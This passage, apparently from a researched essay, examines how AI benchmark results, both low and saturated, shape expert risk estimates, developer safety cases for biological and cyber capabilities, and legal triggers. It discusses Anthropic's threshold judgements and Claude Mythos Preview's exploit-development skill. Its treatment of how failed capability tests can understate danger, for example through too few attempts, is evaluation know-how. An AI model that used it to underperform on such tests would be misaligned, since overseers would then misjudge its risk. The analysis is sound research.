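Experts and officials were no easier to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings did not significantly change AI experts' beliefs. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a prompt about AI's long-term effects did not significantly change whether officials expected AI to be good for the country. Both studies examined the effect of arguments rather than AI test results, and they could have missed small changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that there is little research on how audiences revise their beliefs about AI's gravest risks.

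Many Americans are concerned about AI despite low benchmark scores. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of respondents expected that federal AI regulation would not go far enough, and 27% expected that it would go too far. One survey can't show whether concern would have been higher without the low scores.

### A laboratory trial and a written test

The closest evidence on how a disappointing result affects concern comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77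 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology to predict these figures. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and estimated the risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

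A poor result for AI can therefore reduce concern, at least slightly and among people who study the subject. But no comparison group answered twice without seeing the results, so other news in those three months may have contributed. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates. A randomized trial in a real laboratory deserves more weight than an exam score, so forecasters were not necessarily wrong to lower their estimates because of it.

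The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix problems in experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

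Taken at their word, these experts should have considered the risk five times as high once they learned o3's score. Yet a few months later, novices who could use o3 and other leading models did no better at the core tasks than those who couldn't. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why a written test might overstate the danger:

- The tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.
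- Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.
- Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.
- Participants may have used the models badly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine.

The trial does not show that AI gave no help, because so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing human cells (69% against 55%). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A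 fivefold benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is still plausible.

The result is also specific to novices using the AI of mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models available when the paper came out in February 2026.

### Using a failed test to rule out danger

AI developers use low scores as evidence of safety in a more formal way. Before releasing a model, a developer may want to show that it could not give serious help with a biological or computer attack. It cannot safely test a real attack, so it picks a task that any model capable of giving such help should manage. The argument is:

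1. A model that could give this help would pass the test.
2. This model fails the test, even when testers try hard to get the best out of it.
3. So this model could not give this help.

The first premise holds only if the test is no harder than the dangerous task. Most benchmark builders want nearly the opposite. If they pick unusually hard questions because models fail them, a dangerous model may fail them too, so its low score doesn't rule out the dangerous ability. For instance, GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games was not evidence that it couldn't break into a computer.

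The second premise fails if the test setup holds the model back, as ARC-AGI-3's did. It can also fail if testers give the model too few attempts. A model that produces a working attack 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and an attacker can often see at once which attempt worked. A pass@1 score of 5% would be falsely reassuring. OpenAI allows for this in its tests on simulated computer networks by counting a success if any of 16 attempts works.

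Once a model passes a test that is easier than the real task, the developer can no longer cite failure on that test as evidence that the model is safe. But passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the real task is harder. The developer can build a harder test, run a trial with people, or assume that the danger is real and add safeguards.

According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, for example, the company tested the model on virology, bioweapons knowledge and attack planning. It could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help, so it released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution.

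A year later, more of the tests had stopped being useful. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview under a revised policy that relied less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgement. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the model's safety documentation, reports that the model saturated many of the specific tests, so concluding that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls.

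Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, placed the model above the first threshold and below the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

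In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier model, partly because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk than Mythos 5. Such a comparison is quick, but if the original judgement was wrong, the new one probably is too. In September, it again placed its newest model at the time, Mythos 5.1, below the second threshold, "with some uncertainty".

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that the finding relied heavily on tests run by people. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for the second threshold in May. Tests with people can capture more of the real danger, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1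 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

Precautions also restrict legitimate users. Because of its concerns about weapons, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. The block affected students and medical researchers as well as any attackers.

Anthropic's case only partly fits the five-step argument. As models mastered its biology tests, the company became less certain and added safeguards over more than a year, rather than moving from complacency to sudden alarm.

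### Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking tests

Events in computer security more closely resemble the sudden alarm in the last step. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The company's safety policy did not require the restriction, according to *Section 1* of the same online summary.

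Reactions varied widely. According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, the model made a "nightmare scenario feel more real than ever". Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, records views ranging from the warning that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the claim that small, freely available models could do similar things.

By then many hacking tests were no longer useful. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless".

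In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw in software separately from exploiting a known flaw, for example to run an attacker's own program.

On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Epoch AI gives two reasons why sceptics had wrongly argued that the two models were about equal. Some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum, which left little room for the better model to score higher. Harder tests released later revealed the gap.

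Saturation therefore had the opposite effect to the one the five-step argument predicts. The saturated tests made a real advance look smaller and gave people a reason to dismiss the alarm. Nearly equal scores on a saturated test are weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous.

Even a hard test can understate the danger if readers assume the maximum score is 100%. ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, contains 898 real software flaws, but its builders estimate that models can exploit at most 60% to 70% of them in the required way. A model that exploited half of those would score about 33%.

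The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations reported. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organizations may have searched much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploitation was large but the practical advance in finding flaws was unclear.

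High scores can also mislead. *Against credulous AI hype* objects to a claim by the podcaster Rob Wiblin that Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 72% of the time, against 1% for an earlier model. The test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of its critical defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. The 72% is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to Firefox users. The rise from 1% is still informative, because both models faced the same weakened browser.

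Not everyone was surprised. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured AI's hacking skills since 2023 and has built harder tests as models improved. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in skills that were already improving rapidly. Much of the alarm in April may have been a reasonable response to a real advance. Nobody has shown that low benchmark scores had previously reassured the people who were alarmed.

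### Benchmarks and other triggers in law

The claim that low scores delay rules has the least support, and the timing of some major decisions does not fit it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, when the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was still low. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month after o3 scored 88% on the same benchmark. Politics explains these decisions better than test scores do. Low scores may still have delayed other rules, but showing this would require evidence of lawmakers' reasons, such as interviews or records of debates.

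Eriksson and colleagues list several places where the AI Act uses benchmarks directly. Regulators can use them to decide whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which is a ground for classifying it as a systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists benchmark results among the criteria for that classification, alongside others such as the model's size and number of users. Benchmarks will also help show whether AI used in high-risk settings is accurate and secure enough.

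The Act does not set a threshold score on any named benchmark, which is probably wise. Suppose a law from January 2025 had applied to any model that scored 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. It would have first covered a model in July 2025 if regulators accepted text-only scores with tools, but not until April 2026 if they required scores without tools. The choice of scoring rule could have delayed regulation by nine months, and the exam doesn't measure danger anyway.

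Secret tests avoid some of these problems because developers can't train for questions they never see. Constantin reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. But outsiders can't check how officials choose the questions in a classified test, or whether a low score reflects safety or an unusually hard test.

A law can also use a trigger that doesn't depend on tests. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

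| Trigger | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Measures what the model can do | Depends on the choice of tasks and the test setup, and wears out |
| Computing power used in training | Developers can estimate it before the model exists | Misses efficient models that become capable with less |
| Developer's revenue | Accountants can check it, and small companies escape the burden | Misses a dangerous model from a small company or one that gives it away |

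Neither computing power nor revenue depends on which tasks AI fails, so selecting hard questions can't distort them. But both are only rough guides to danger. Scores rose steeply in ARC Prize's contest for programs on limited hardware, which shows how much developers can gain without more computing power. It makes sense to use computing power or revenue to decide which developers must test their models, and the tests to decide which safeguards each model needs.

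### Acting too early or too late

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave them unprepared for a sudden advance.

In his argument about underclaiming, Samuel Bowman emphasizes the danger of waiting, since people who believe AI is weak will not prepare for stronger systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that dismissing language models was more the norm than the exception after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But it attributes this dismissal to people's difficulty in grasping exponential growth, not to the choice of tests.

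The opposite concern is that exaggerated claims lead governments to spend money and attention on dangers that don't exist, and to restrict useful research. One of Bowman's own points about trust also applies here, since people who hear repeated warnings about disasters that don't happen may ignore a later, accurate one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows a rough comparison of the two errors. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, the difference of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 expected deaths for each year these measures are delayed.

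If there is only a 10% chance that AI gives this much help, the figure falls to 85. In the laboratory trial, only about one novice in twenty finished the core tasks with AI, and those tasks were simpler than making influenza. A government that had imposed costly rules in 2025 because of o3's virology score would probably have gained little that year. These calculations combine the median answers of a few dozen people to hypothetical questions, so they are more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for making it.

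The drawbacks of a precaution and how easy it is to undo matter as much as the size of the risk. Screening DNA orders also protects against attackers who don't use AI, so it is useful even if warnings about AI are exaggerated. Blocking nearly all biology questions is harder to justify on weak evidence, though a company can reverse it quickly.

The biology forecasts contain both errors. Most of the experts and superforecasters in the earlier survey thought AI would take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, most respondents expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did, and virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. Correcting the first error by relying more on test scores would have made the second worse.

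Parry and colleagues also tried a method that could guard against both. They asked forecasters in advance how they would respond to the results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Governments could likewise decide which results would trigger which rules before the results are known.
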